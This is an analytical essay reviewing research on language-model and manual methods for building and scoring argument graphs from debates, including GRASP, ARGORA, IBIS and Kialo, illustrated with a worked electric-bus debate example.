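| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.578 | 0 |
| Debate on every pair | 0.561 | 2,407 |
| Debate only where the manager was unsure | 0.585 | 332 |

Debating every pair did worse than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro directly. The debates corrected 249 of the manager's labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. When the manager was already confident, it was usually right, and one debater then had to argue for a wrong answer, sometimes well enough to mislead the judge.

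Debating only the 332 pairs where the manager's top probability was 70% or less gave the best score, but this is weak evidence that debate helped. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is 0.007, and Baba and Chudziak didn't test whether it could be due to chance. They also chose the 70% threshold after seeing how several thresholds scored on the same essays. With a threshold of 75%, the score fell to 0.571, below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. On another measure, which weights each label by how common it is, the step-by-step prompt scored 0.684 and the selective debate scored 0.672.

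The debate also added a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the final answer on each uncertain pair. Some or all of the improvement over the manager may therefore come from having that model recheck the pairs. Baba and Chudziak could have tested this by sending the same 332 pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro without any debate.

Selective debate had a lower F1 for "no link" (0.698) than the step-by-step prompt (0.716), even though its judge was instructed to penalise invented links.

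In the bus debate, the same-paragraph rule would keep the system from comparing A2 with N2, which come in different speeches. Without the rule, one debater would argue that the clause on overnight charging answers the grid objection, the other might argue that it only describes the bus, and the judge would at least have to decide. The judge's default could well favour "no link", since the clause never mentions the grid. A rule against invented links probably makes a program miss more real links that speakers left implicit.

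### Newer models and longer debates

Nobody seems to have repeated the test of Sanayei and colleagues with newer models, so it is hard to say exactly how much link recovery has improved since 2024. The F1 scores from later experiments can't be compared directly because the texts and scoring rules differ.

Newer models are good at judging a single pair of arguments. Misra and colleagues tested six models on iDebate, a website whose editors pair each point with a counterpoint. Averaged over the models, a counterpoint scored 0.756 as an attack on its point, and other possible attacks on that point scored much lower. This is an easy case because the editors wrote each counterpoint as a direct reply.

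Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. They used arguments from European Parliament debates, where speakers discuss the numbered provisions of a proposal. Experts in EU politics labelled 481 pairs as attack, support or neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no examples or extra training, matched their labels 74% of the time, with an F1 of 0.78. This was close to the 76.6% of pairs on which two experts agreed with each other. The larger models also did better on these debates than smaller ones trained specifically for the task.

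A model that does well on selected pairs of arguments can still produce a poor graph if most pairs in the debate are unlinked. The three debates that Cunningham and colleagues turned into graphs have between 107 and 198 arguments each. Suppose a debate has 150 arguments and about 150 true links, which leaves over 11,000 of its 11,175 pairs unlinked. A model that finds 80% of the true links and wrongly links only 5% of the other pairs would draw about 120 right links and 550 wrong ones. Its precision would be about 0.18, although it judged nearly 95% of the pairs correctly. Cunningham and colleagues didn't check whole graphs against human ones. To save money, they built the graphs with a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which matched the experts' labels 68% of the time.

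Language models may still be particularly weak at recovering implicit replies. According to Baba and Chudziak, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, found that even the best models have trouble detecting implicit criticism. The clause about overnight charging is an example of implicit criticism.

The texts for which studies report whole-graph scores are also short. Even at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the speeches in a high school policy debate come to 7,800 words. Bhargava and colleagues left out every conversation above 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, because of limited computing power. Models released since these experiments can surely read an entire round, but none of the studies shows how many of the round's links a model would recover, or how often it would record an answered argument as dropped.

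None of these systems was tested on speakers who had a reason to mislead it. A debater who knows that a program will draw the graph could write "this answers their point about the grid" before a sentence that doesn't answer it. The instruction to penalise unsupported links might catch this, but Baba and Chudziak tested it only on essays by students who did not know that a program would read them.

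## Computing a ranking or verdict from an extracted graph

Getting a ranking or verdict from an argument graph requires a rule for evaluating it, called a semantics. Classical semantics pick out sets of arguments that can be accepted together. Gradual semantics instead give each argument a number for how well it holds up against its attackers. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and two people who apply the same formula to the same graph get the same numbers. This let Sanayei and colleagues use one such formula as the answer key when they asked language models to rank arguments.

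The numbers are only as good as the links, though, and a list of strengths still doesn't show who won.

### How GRASP scores arguments

Under the neutralisation rule of Misra and colleagues, an argument is either structurally sufficient or not, so the rule can't rank two arguments that both pass. Their ranking method, GRASP, is a graded version of the rule.

A language model first scores how strongly each argument attacks every other argument, from 0 to 1. A debate with 20 arguments needs 380 scores. Each prompt contains only the two arguments being scored, not the motion, the rest of the transcript or the order of the speeches. The scores go into a table W, where W<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly argument i attacks argument j.

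A second table, D, records defences. By default it is the square of W, meaning the matrix product of W with itself:

D<sub>kj</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>ki</sub> W<sub>ij</sub>

Argument k defends argument j when k attacks an argument that attacks j, and the strength of the defence is the product of the strengths of the two attacks. If two arguments attack each other, each would also defend itself under this formula, so the published code removes self-defence.

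Every argument starts with a strength s of 1. The program then updates all the strengths repeatedly until they stop changing:

new s<sub>j</sub> = (1 − γ) s<sub>j</sub> + γ × (1 + β Σ<sub>k</sub> D<sub>kj</sub> s<sub>k</sub>) / (1 + α Σ<sub>i</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> s<sub>i</sub>)

Attackers increase the denominator and defenders increase the numerator, each in proportion to its current strength. The attack weight α is 1 and the defence weight β is 0.6. The damping factor γ is 0.9, so each round moves a strength 90% of the way to its new value. Damping steadies the calculation but doesn't change the values it settles on. GRASP stands for "Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation", but the default version uses no support links, so A1's support for the motion in the bus debate isn't counted.

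Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle on a single answer if α and β are small enough. For α, the limit is one quarter divided by the largest total attack on any argument. Even in the small graph of the bus debate, where two full-strength objections attack A1, α would have to be 1/8 or less for the proof to apply. The parameters they use are far outside the proven range. They point out that the proof covers the worst case, and the calculation did settle for every artificial graph they tested.

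### The bus debate in numbers

A2 splits into a range reply (the new model keeps its range in winter) and a charging reply (it charges overnight, within the power the depot already draws). Suppose the scoring model gives N1 and N2 a score of 1 as attacks on A1, each reply 0.8 as an attack on its target, and every other pair 0.

Nothing attacks the two replies, so both stay at 1. N2 faces one attack worth 0.8 × 1, so its strength is 1 / 1.8 = 0.56, and N1 gets the same. A1 has two defenders worth 0.8 each and two attackers worth 0.56 each:

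A1 = (1 + 0.6 × 1.6) / (1 + 1.11) = 1.96 / 2.11 = 0.93

If the model misses the charging reply and scores it 0 against N2, nothing attacks N2 and its strength is 1. A1 loses a defender and faces a stronger attacker:

A1 = (1 + 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.56 + 1) = 1.48 / 2.56 = 0.58

| Argument | Both replies found | Charging reply missed |
|---|---|---|
| Range reply | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Charging reply | 1.00 | 1.00 |
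| A1 (cheaper over its lifetime) | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| N1 (winter range) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| N2 (grid connection) | 0.56 | 1.00 |

A1 drops from well above both objections to barely above the one that the affirmative openly answered. Without the defence term (β = 0), A1 would score 0.47 even with both replies found, which is below both objections.

N2 overtakes A1 if the model lowers its score for the charging reply to about 0.35, so the model can change the order without missing the link completely. It could easily score the reply that low if it took the clause mainly as a description of the bus.

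A false link can do similar damage. N3, the negative's claim that nobody answered the grid point, is untrue, but a model given only N3 and the charging reply couldn't detect that and might treat N3 as an attack. If it scored that attack at 0.5, the charging reply's score would fall to 0.67, N2's would rise to 0.81 and A1's would drop to 0.76. Under the yes-or-no test, A1 would still be sufficient because the charging reply attacks N2, but N2, the objection to A1, would also be sufficient because N3 attacks the charging reply.

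Strengths can also exceed 1. If each reply scored a full 1 against its target, A1 would reach 1.10 and outrank arguments that nobody had attacked. With the parameters Misra and colleagues chose, GRASP can therefore break a condition from their tests on small artificial graphs, that an unattacked argument should not rank below an attacked one. Perhaps, though, an argument should gain something from surviving two objections.

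### The dropped-argument rule as an axiom

Misra and colleagues state four axioms for structural sufficiency. An argument with no attackers is sufficient (baseline sufficiency), and an argument with any unattacked attacker is not (attack sensitivity). Attacking an attacker cancels its attack, and only connected arguments affect each other. They note on their project page that in GRASP, an argument with no attackers settles at exactly 1 whatever α and β are.

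Baseline sufficiency is the formal counterpart of the rule that a dropped argument counts as conceded. If nobody answers N2, it is sufficient in the graph and keeps its full strength. Attack sensitivity then determines how this unanswered objection affects A1.

The axiom is cruder than the tournament rule. Most judges ignore a bare assertion even when the other side doesn't answer it, but in the graph it scores 1 like any other unattacked argument. Judges also excuse a team that had no chance to answer, but the graph doesn't record when each argument was made. Everything new in the last speech goes unattacked, so the formula favours whoever speaks last, much as GPT-4 did in the experiments of Liang and colleagues. Ignoring the order of speeches can also help a side that drops an argument. A program that scores every pair of arguments may treat something the side said earlier as an attack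 on a later objection, and so credit it with an answer it never gave.

### Agreement between models

To test GRASP, Misra and colleagues had five language models generate 300 debates on 50 motions, with 7,000 arguments in all. In each of 50 debates, the models wrote 40 arguments without seeing one another's. In each of the other 250, one model argued both sides over ten turns, producing 20 arguments.

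Six other models judged the debates: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash. Each model ranked the arguments directly from the text. Each also scored all the pairs, and GRASP computed a second ranking from those scores. In a third condition, the researchers gave the judges a definition of structural sufficiency and asked them to rank the arguments by it directly.

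The main measure was Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of arguments that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The table gives the average tau over pairs of judges, along with the average overlap between their top three arguments.

| Method | Tau, independent arguments | Tau, ten-turn debates | Top-three overlap, independent | Top-three overlap, ten-turn |
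|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Direct ranking with the definition | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| GRASP | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Two judges put about two-thirds of the pairs in the same order with direct ranking, compared with half by chance, and about 81% with GRASP. The result barely depends on the settings, since a search over 64 combinations of α, β and γ found nothing noticeably better than the original choice.

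The improvement is smaller at the top of the ranking, the part that probably matters most to a judge. Two GRASP rankings still share only about half of their top three arguments. When the judges had only the definition, their agreement almost disappeared on the ten-turn debates. They may be unable to work out attacks and counterattacks among 20 arguments without writing them down.

### Why agreement isn't correctness

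If every judge ranked the arguments by word count, tau would be 1 but the ranking would be worthless. A fixed formula removes disagreement over how to combine impressions, but it can't show that the impressions were right or that the formula combines them sensibly. Nobody has a correct ranking of these 7,000 arguments to compare with.

GRASP's rankings are also close to a simple tally of attacks. Across the debates, an argument's rank correlates at about −0.96 with the total attack on it, so the top argument is usually the one that the others contradict least. In a debate on giving young people's votes more weight, GRASP put an argument about secure blockchain voting platforms in the top three of 40 for all six judges. When asked directly, the same models ranked it between 17th and 39th. Misra and colleagues take such cases as evidence that GRASP finds structurally important arguments. A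 simpler explanation is that few of the other arguments concerned blockchain, so few contradicted this one. The models had written the arguments independently and had no chance to answer it, so the lack of attacks doesn't mean they conceded it.

The ten-turn debates are better in this respect, but the prompt required only the side against the motion to address the previous turn. It also gave each turn an assigned angle, such as legal or economic, which must have discouraged direct replies.

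Unlike the rankings, the pair scores were checked against human judgments, in the iDebate test described earlier. The test covered 12 pages with 304 arguments, including 152 of the editors' pairs of point and counterpoint. The counterpoints averaged 0.76 as attacks on their points, and the other arguments on the page averaged 0.38. A real counterpoint would outscore a randomly chosen other attack about 83% of the time. The counterpoint was the strongest attacker of its point in 23% of cases and among the five strongest in 67%. These results are much better than chance, and the 23% and 67% figures may understate the models' skill, because other arguments on the page can also be good objections.

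The average score of 0.38 for other pairs is a problem for detecting dropped arguments, even though the intended counterpoints average 0.76. A page has about 25 arguments, so each point has some 23 other possible attackers, whose scores add up to nearly 9. The counterpoint written to answer it contributes only about 8% of the total, so the point's strength would hardly have changed if the editors had left that counterpoint out. In the bus example all the irrelevant pairs scored 0, which makes a missing reply much easier to notice than it would be in a real table of scores.

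If researchers keep only the clear attacks, the judges disagree again. Misra and colleagues drew graphs of a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, keeping only attacks that scored above 0.6. The six models' graphs looked quite different, even though their raw scores correlated strongly, mostly between 0.55 and 0.95. This can happen because correlation ignores scale. Suppose a cautious judge halves every score in the bus example, giving each objection 0.5 and each reply 0.4. Its scores correlate perfectly with the original ones, and GRASP still ranks A1 just ahead of the objections, 0.72 to 0.71. But no score passes 0.6, so its graph has no links, and A1 is sufficient only because nothing seems to attack it. Anyone who shows people such a graph as the record of who answered whom has to pick a threshold, and the resulting graph isn't as stable as the rankings.

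### From strengths to a winner

GRASP ranks arguments, so picking a debate's winner takes another step. Misra and colleagues tested one method on 6,967 online debates in which people had voted for the more convincing side. They added up the strengths of each side's arguments and predicted that the side with the higher total would win. This was right 49.3% of the time, and the difference in totals had practically no correlation with the margin of the vote (−0.009). Predictions based on counting attackers were right about 51% of the time. The side against the motion won 59% of these debates, so always predicting that side would have been more accurate than all the formulas.

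They conclude that structural strength and persuasiveness are different. They may be right, but their test is weak evidence for it, because a score that measured nothing would also fail to predict the vote. The attack scores came from an older, smaller model trained to detect contradictions between sentences, not from the language models in the main experiment. Adding up strengths is also a poor way to pick a winner. In the bus debate, the affirmative leads by 2.93 to 1.11 when both replies are found. When the charging reply is missed, it still leads by 2.58 to 1.56, although its only reason to buy the buses is now weaker than the grid objection. A side can also raise its total by making more arguments, which would reward spreading.

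An earlier attempt, *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes, 2022), used 29 debates from a university tournament in Catalan. The debates average about 4,800 words, and a jury had scored each one. Annotators made the graphs by hand, marking every supporting, conflicting and rephrasing link across each debate, so errors in automatic link extraction can't explain the results.

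They merged units joined by support or rephrase links into single arguments, kept the conflicts as attacks, and applied two classical rules for accepting arguments. Naive semantics looks for the largest sets in which no argument attacks another. Preferred semantics also requires each set to defend itself, meaning its members must attack every outside argument that attacks one of them. They counted the accepted arguments on each side and gave the debate to the side with more.

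In the bus debate, the only preferred set contains A1 and both replies, so the affirmative wins 3–0. If the charging reply's link is missing, the preferred set contains N2 and the two replies. The affirmative still wins 2–1, even though A1 is no longer accepted. Counting accepted arguments has the same flaw as adding up strengths, because it gives a reply as much weight as the claim it protects.

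Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues trained their systems on 23 debates and tested them on six. The scores below are weighted F1 over three runs. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 for each side, weighted by how often that side won.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.55 |
| Counting accepted arguments, naive rule | 0.48 |
| Counting accepted arguments, preferred rule | 0.53 |
| Neural network reading the transcript | 0.33 |
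| Neural network reading the whole annotated graph | 0.33 |
| Naive rule, then a network reading the accepted arguments | 0.64 |
| Preferred rule, then a network reading the accepted arguments | 0.52 |

The formal rules alone did no better than guessing. The best system used the graph to select arguments and then judged their text, which fits the case for combining structure with prose. But six debates are too few to conclude much, since each one changes the share of correct verdicts by 17 points. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues think the looser naive rule helped mainly by producing more training examples, 471 accepted sets compared with 32. Juries also score delivery and fluency, which argument graphs don't contain. The neural networks predate current language models, and the one that read transcripts gave every debate to the side in favour, so its score of 0.33 doesn't show how well a current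 model could judge from the prose alone.

*Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024) describes a model that updates the graph's nodes turn by turn, because ordinary graph networks may miss how an exchange develops. It predicted the winners of online debates more accurately than earlier systems on several datasets. This supports recording when each argument was made, though it doesn't show that the winners deserved to win.

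### ARGORA and a judge that can't see the graph

If the questions have known answers, researchers can test whether a graph leads to the right verdict. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARGORA* with a system in which several copies of a language model, called "experts", discuss a question. Each expert gives an answer with reasons, and the experts then add arguments that support or attack what others have said. The graph is built during the discussion, so nobody has to extract it from prose afterwards. Each answer is the root of its own tree, and every argument has exactly one target, so a reply like A2 would have to be two entries.

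Another copy of the model, the orchestrator, gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics then raises or lowers each score according to the argument's supporters and attackers, and the answer with the highest final score wins. An argument that nobody attacks or supports keeps its base score, so a base score of 0.3 for the unsupported claim in N2 would stay at 0.3 if nobody attacked the claim. This rule differs from GRASP's axiom and resembles Prasad and Nguyen's instruction to judges to rate a dropped argument as if it had not been dropped.

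The system can also delete one link at a time and recompute the result, which shows how much each link mattered. In the GRASP numbers for the bus debate, deleting the link from the charging reply to N2 lowers A1's score by 0.35, while deleting N2's attack on A1 raises it by only 0.02, because the affirmative had answered N2. A judge short of time could use these figures to decide which link to check against the transcript first, which here would be the one from the half-sentence about overnight charging.

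Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA on seven question sets, with three experts and GPT-4o-mini playing every role. They compared it with the same model answering once or by majority vote of three attempts, each with two different prompts. In the table, "highest base score" is the accuracy the system would have had without the graph calculation, worked out from the number of answers the calculation changed.

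| Questions | Number | Best baseline | Highest base score | After the graph calculation | Answers corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 500 | 61.8% | 62.0% | 63.8% | 20 / 11 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 82.2% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 14 / 5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 500 | 82.6% | 87.4% | 88.2% | 8 / 4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 45.9% | 43.9% | 45.0% | 12 / 10 |
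| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2% | 63.6% | 66.4% | 14 / 7 |
| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3% | 53.9% | 52.3% | 7 / 11 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8% | 56.0% | 56.4% | 9 / 8 |

The graph calculation corrected 84 wrong answers and made 56 correct answers wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this favourable would occur about 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but the net gain is 28 questions out of 2,454, or about one percentage point. Nearly all of the system's largest gain over the baselines, on TruthfulQA, came from the experts' answers and the orchestrator's scores, before the graph calculation.

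ARGORA's calculation corrected 75 answers and made 52 right answers wrong on the five hardest sets, using GPT-5-mini and five experts. The whole system, including the override step described below, beat the best baseline on three of the sets by at most 1.6 points and lost on the other two by 2.0 and 2.7 points. The majority vote also used far fewer calls to the model, since it skips the discussion. ARGORA's clearest success was on team allocation, where 17 answers changed from wrong to right and three changed from right to wrong. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to keep track of a problem before structured argument helps it. This is plausible, but a single set of 250 questions is weak evidence.

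Jin and colleagues also compared the graph's verdict with that of the orchestrator acting as a judge. The orchestrator read the competing answers and a compressed transcript, without the graph or its strengths, and rated its confidence in each answer. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the answer it rated highest matched the graph's verdict on all but 136 of the 2,454 questions. The two verdicts aren't really independent, because the same model had assigned the base scores used in the graph calculation.

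When the judge's verdict differs from the graph's, ARGORA can override the graph. It searches for a single link whose deletion would make the graph agree with the judge. It deletes that link if the judge's confidence in its answer is at least as high as the confidence calculated for the graph's answer, and if the improved agreement outweighs the changes to the other strengths. The override changed accuracy by one or two questions on three of the seven sets and did not change it on the other four. The confidence condition seems to be necessary. When Jin and colleagues removed it and ignored the size of the changes to the other strengths, the override corrected three answers and made three correct ones wrong on MMLU-Pro. On team allocation, it corrected none and made five wrong.

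The override also weakens the main argument for using a graph, which is that readers can see why an answer won. In an override, the judge chooses the answer and the system removes whichever link conflicts with that choice. In the bus debate, a judge who missed the clause about overnight charging might vote for the negative, and the system could then delete the affirmative's reply to N2 to make the graph agree. Jin and colleagues' report on each decision lists any such deletion, so a careful reader could check whether the clause did answer N2.

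## Typed claims with prose bodies, from IBIS to Kialo

Long before ARGORA, people entered arguments into a graph by hand, giving each claim a type and a body of prose.

### Issues, positions and arguments

The oldest of these schemes is IBIS, short for Issue-Based Information Systems, which Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*. Rittel, a design theorist, thought problems of public policy have no definitive solutions and planners make progress on them by arguing. He and Kunz designed IBIS to help groups raise, organise and settle the issues behind political decisions. According to their abstract, reprinted on CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, government agencies were already testing three manual versions.

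Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman presented a software version, gIBIS, in 1988 (the g stands for "graphical"). It has three main types of node.

| Type | What it holds | Where it can attach |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A question the group has to settle | It can stand alone, question any other node, or broaden or narrow another issue |
| Position | A possible answer | It responds to an issue |
| Argument | A reason | It supports or objects to a position |

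Each node has a short title, shown in the diagram, and a body of text. Readers can follow the links from title to title and open a body when they want the evidence or qualifications.

In gIBIS, an argument can't attach directly to another argument. To dispute one, a contributor raises a new issue that questions it, and others take positions on that issue. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) describes a looser version, in which an argument can support or object to either a position or another argument.

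### The grid objection gets its own slot

Under the looser rules, the bus debate becomes seven entries.

| Entry | Type | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Should the city buy electric buses? | Issue | |
| Yes | Position | The issue |
| A1: cheaper over their lifetime | Supporting argument | Yes |
| N1: winter range | Objection | A1 |
| N2: grid connection | Objection | A1 |
| The new model keeps its range | Objection | N1 |
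| Overnight charging stays within the depot's power | Objection | N2 |

Until the affirmative replies, N2 has no entry under it, and both sides can see that. In the spoken debate the affirmative answered N2 with half a sentence. Here it has to create an entry, label it an objection and choose N2 as its target. The entry's body also has room for details the half sentence left out, such as how much power the fleet needs and how much the depot already draws at night.

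In strict gIBIS, the affirmative would instead raise the issue "Can the depot's connection charge the fleet?", with "no" and "yes" as positions. This makes the factual disagreement clearer, but it puts the answer further from the claim about cost.

An empty slot in an IBIS map is less informative than an empty cell in a flow. The map has no speeches, so a slot may be empty because nobody has an answer or because nobody has looked. A filled map can mislead too. If the affirmative still thinks of overnight charging as a detail about the new bus, it will probably put the clause in the body of the entry on winter range, where it is as easy to miss as it was in the speech.

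### Dialogue mapping

Conklin later developed dialogue mapping, a way of using IBIS in meetings. People talk as they normally would while a facilitator builds the map on a screen everyone can see. She writes each contribution in a few words as a question, an idea, or an argument for or against an idea, and links it to existing entries. She then checks the entry with the speaker and corrects the summary or link if it is wrong.

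In the bus debate, she would put the range reply under N1. If she was unsure where the rest of the sentence belonged, she could ask, "Is that also about the grid?" The speaker would say yes, and the negative would hear it in time to respond. The two tournament judges who disagreed about the clause couldn't ask, and neither could the annotators who had to guess what Andy Burnham meant by "So creeping up."

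A judge in a contest probably shouldn't ask, though, because the affirmative would learn from the question that N2 still needs an answer. Dialogue mapping suits groups trying to understand a problem together, whose members have little reason to misdescribe their own remarks. The facilitator also has to keep up with the conversation, so it can't move at anything like the speed of a policy debate.

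It is hard to say how well these early tools worked because the evidence is mostly case studies of small groups. Klein, Spada and Calabretta note in *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* that people had used argumentation systems almost exclusively for small-scale deliberations.

### The Deliberatorium

The Deliberatorium is the system they tested at a larger scale. Mark Klein of MIT has been developing it since 2007, when he introduced it under an earlier name in *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007). Its maps contain questions, possible answers, criteria for a good answer, and arguments for or against an answer or another argument. Participants can also rate the entries.

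A contributor breaks her comment into single points, checks whether the map already has them, and attaches each one where it belongs. Moderators can reject a post or help to place it. Klein (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, says that software that compares the meanings of texts can find most duplicates. Somebody should still check its suggestions, because such software often rates a sentence and its denial as similar. For example, "The depot can charge the fleet" answers N2, and deleting it as a duplicate would remove that answer.

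The first field test took place in December 2007, when engineering students at the University of Naples spent three weeks mapping the debate over biofuels in Italy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate* puts the number of students at 220. Iandoli and Zollo (2010), in *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation*, describe a community of 160 that produced around 5,000 posts, and they believed the result was the largest online argument map ever built.

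According to an account on Management Innovation eXchange, a management website, about two-thirds of the posts had the right structure at first, and about 85% did by the end. The rest almost always needed only a simple fix, such as relabelling a supporting argument that somebody had called an "idea". Two part-time moderators were enough, by the same account. But Iandoli and Zollo say the map needed substantial moderation to stay well organised.

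Both descriptions may be right. If 15% to 33% of 5,000 posts needed fixing, the moderators made 750 to 1,650 corrections, or roughly 18 to 40 a day each over three weeks. That is manageable if most corrections only changed a label, but the moderators also had to read the correct posts to find the ones that needed fixing.

Iandoli and Zollo also found that participants talked a lot outside the map, possibly because its format got in the way of conversation. This can mislead anyone using the map to find unanswered arguments. If the affirmative answered N2 in a side discussion, N2 would still have nothing under it on the map.

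### Comparing maps with forums

The Naples trial had no comparison group, but a later trial with members of the Italian Democratic Party did. In that trial, 640 volunteers and ten moderators were randomly assigned to a conventional forum or the argument map, and spent three weeks discussing which electoral system Italy should adopt (Iandoli 2016).

Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting argumentation in online political debate*, report that the forum produced more activity and more ideas than the map, and that its users thought the collaboration had gone better. The map had fewer self-referential arguments, presumably ones in which people backed up their own posts, and its users viewed and rated other people's contributions more. A workshop paper by Spada, Klein and colleagues, *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, concluded from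 a pilot that the choice of tool didn't significantly change how active people were or how many stayed, but the 2017 journal article is probably the better guide.

A map should have fewer posts than a forum because it is designed to hold each idea only once. That can't explain why the map also had fewer ideas. Some people may have had a point to make but not wanted to work out where to put it in the map.

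Klein's 2025 paper reports a different comparison, with more than 400 people in each group. He recruited them through social media, almost all in the UK, and asked them to discuss eight *New York Times* articles on subjects such as vaccination and Brexit. One group used a forum and the other the Deliberatorium, both without moderators. Google's Perspective API, a widely used program, rated the toxicity of each post from 0 to 1.

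| Tool | Posts | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 915 | 0.19 |
| Deliberatorium | 812 | 0.14 |

The difference was far too large to be due to chance, and posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum as in the map. Klein argues that people in a forum exaggerate to get noticed as new posts pile up, while in a map every point stays visible beside competing ones, so careful arguments work better.

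The map's format may also lower the average without making anybody more polite. Someone who would have written one angry comment in a forum may have to enter a neutral question first and then an angry answer, which halves the average. The rating program is unreliable on individual posts, too. Klein's example is a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert", which scored only 4 out of 100.

The study doesn't report how many posts had the wrong type or were in the wrong place. That number would have been useful because participants posted about twice each and had no moderators to correct them, whereas people in Naples improved with practice over about 30 posts each.

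### Kialo

Kialo, a public debating website, uses a simpler scheme. A discussion starts from one claim, called the thesis, and every other claim is a pro or con under an existing claim. Unlike the Deliberatorium, Kialo has no separate type for questions, so the discussion forms a single tree. In public discussions, participants normally suggest claims, and people with editing rights decide whether to accept, reword, move or reject them.

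Kialo labels a claim by how it bears on the one directly above it, so both halves of A2 would be cons. They are easy to mislabel as pros because the affirmative speaker is arguing for the buses.

Researchers like Kialo because its users have already separated and linked the claims, as annotators do for *Question Time*. *GraphNLI* (2022) used 1,560 discussions, the most complete copy of the site as of January 2020, with the text of each claim, its place in the tree and users' votes on its impact. In the vast majority of these discussions, between 40% and 60% of the links are supports. In QT30, the *Question Time* corpus, supports outnumber attacks by more than five to one. Kialo asks for reasons on both sides, so its format probably accounts for much of the difference.

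GraphNLI and *Who has the last word?* (2019), a study of how to sample online discussions, both treat each Kialo comment as a self-contained argument because moderators enforce that rule. *Who has the last word?* also treats the pro and con labels as accurate because of the moderation. Strict moderation is a good reason to expect few errors, but it doesn't show how many there are. A copy of the finished tree shows where each claim ended up but not how many times somebody moved it, so it leaves out the moderators' work.

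The same study illustrates what happens when researchers compute verdicts from such a tree. A claim counts as justified if no justified claim attacks it, so the newest reply in a chain of attacks is always justified. That reply defeats the claim above it, which makes the next one up justified, and the pattern alternates up the chain. On a website with no final speech, anyone can reverse the result by adding one more con at the bottom.

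### Choosing a type too early

Typed systems require contributors to classify a thought before they have fully formed it. The affirmative speaker in A2 is thinking about the new bus. She may not have noticed that overnight charging is relevant to the grid objection, or she may suspect it is but not know whether to label her point an objection to N2, an argument for the new model, or a new question about the depot. If a form requires a type and a target, she has to guess, stop to work it out, or give up and make the point somewhere else.

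The trial results fit this objection. A third of early posts in Naples had the wrong structure, participants talked outside the map, and the Italian forum produced more ideas than the map. But none of the trials isolates the burden of assigning types, since the people using maps also had to learn an unfamiliar website.

Some of this effort is useful, because working out what a point answers is part of thinking it through. A speaker who had to choose a target for the charging clause might have realised that it needed figures. The work also seems to get easier with practice, and most of the errors in Naples were minor. The objection is strongest when people are exploring an unfamiliar problem and much weaker in a prepared debate, where each side knows what it is answering.

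One remedy is to let contributors write untyped notes, which they or a moderator sort by type afterwards. This lets people think in prose, but someone else often does the sorting and has to guess what the author meant. In a timed debate, the sorting would have to happen before the other side's next speech, or the opponents wouldn't know which points had received an answer.

In dialogue mapping, a facilitator takes the burden off speakers entirely, but every conversation needs its own skilled facilitator. The method therefore works for a meeting of ten but is hard to extend to the hundreds of people who used the Deliberatorium at once.

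Software can also suggest a type and a place for the author to confirm. The experiments on QT30 suggest that this is a sensible division of labour, because the models were poor at finding links but good at labelling them once given the right pair. A program could show the speaker each open objection and ask whether her new point answers it. She knows what she meant, so her answer about N2 would be reliable, at least if she had nothing to gain from a false one.

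### GroundWork

Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, present a system that labels most parts of an argument by type for the user. She uploads a set of documents, a language model extracts the arguments in them, and she assembles and edits her own argument from the pieces. The types come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into six roles.

| Role | What it does | In the bus debate |
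|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Electric buses cost less over their lifetime |
| Grounds | Give the evidence | Power is cheaper than diesel |
| Warrant | Explains why the evidence matters | Fuel is a large enough share of the lifetime cost (unstated) |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Figures on what bus fleets cost to run (nobody gave any) |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim | Where the depot's supply is strong enough |
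| Rebuttal | States when the claim may fail | N1 and N2 |

GroundWork keeps two graphs. One holds everything the model extracted, with links to the source passages, and nobody can change it during the analysis. The other is the user's working argument. She can copy pieces into it, write new ones, change their links, and mark them as confirmed, questioned or rejected. The model can propose additions, but they enter the working argument only when she accepts them. If she changes something that one of the model's earlier summaries relied on, the system marks that summary as out of date.

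Vink and colleagues illustrate this with an invented lawyer defending the US Air Force in a real case. Devin Kelley carried out a mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, after the Air Force had failed to report his criminal record to the FBI. The victims' families argue that this failure caused the deaths. The lawyer loads six public documents and asks for evidence on the families' claim. Nearly all of it supports the claim, and two pieces oppose it.

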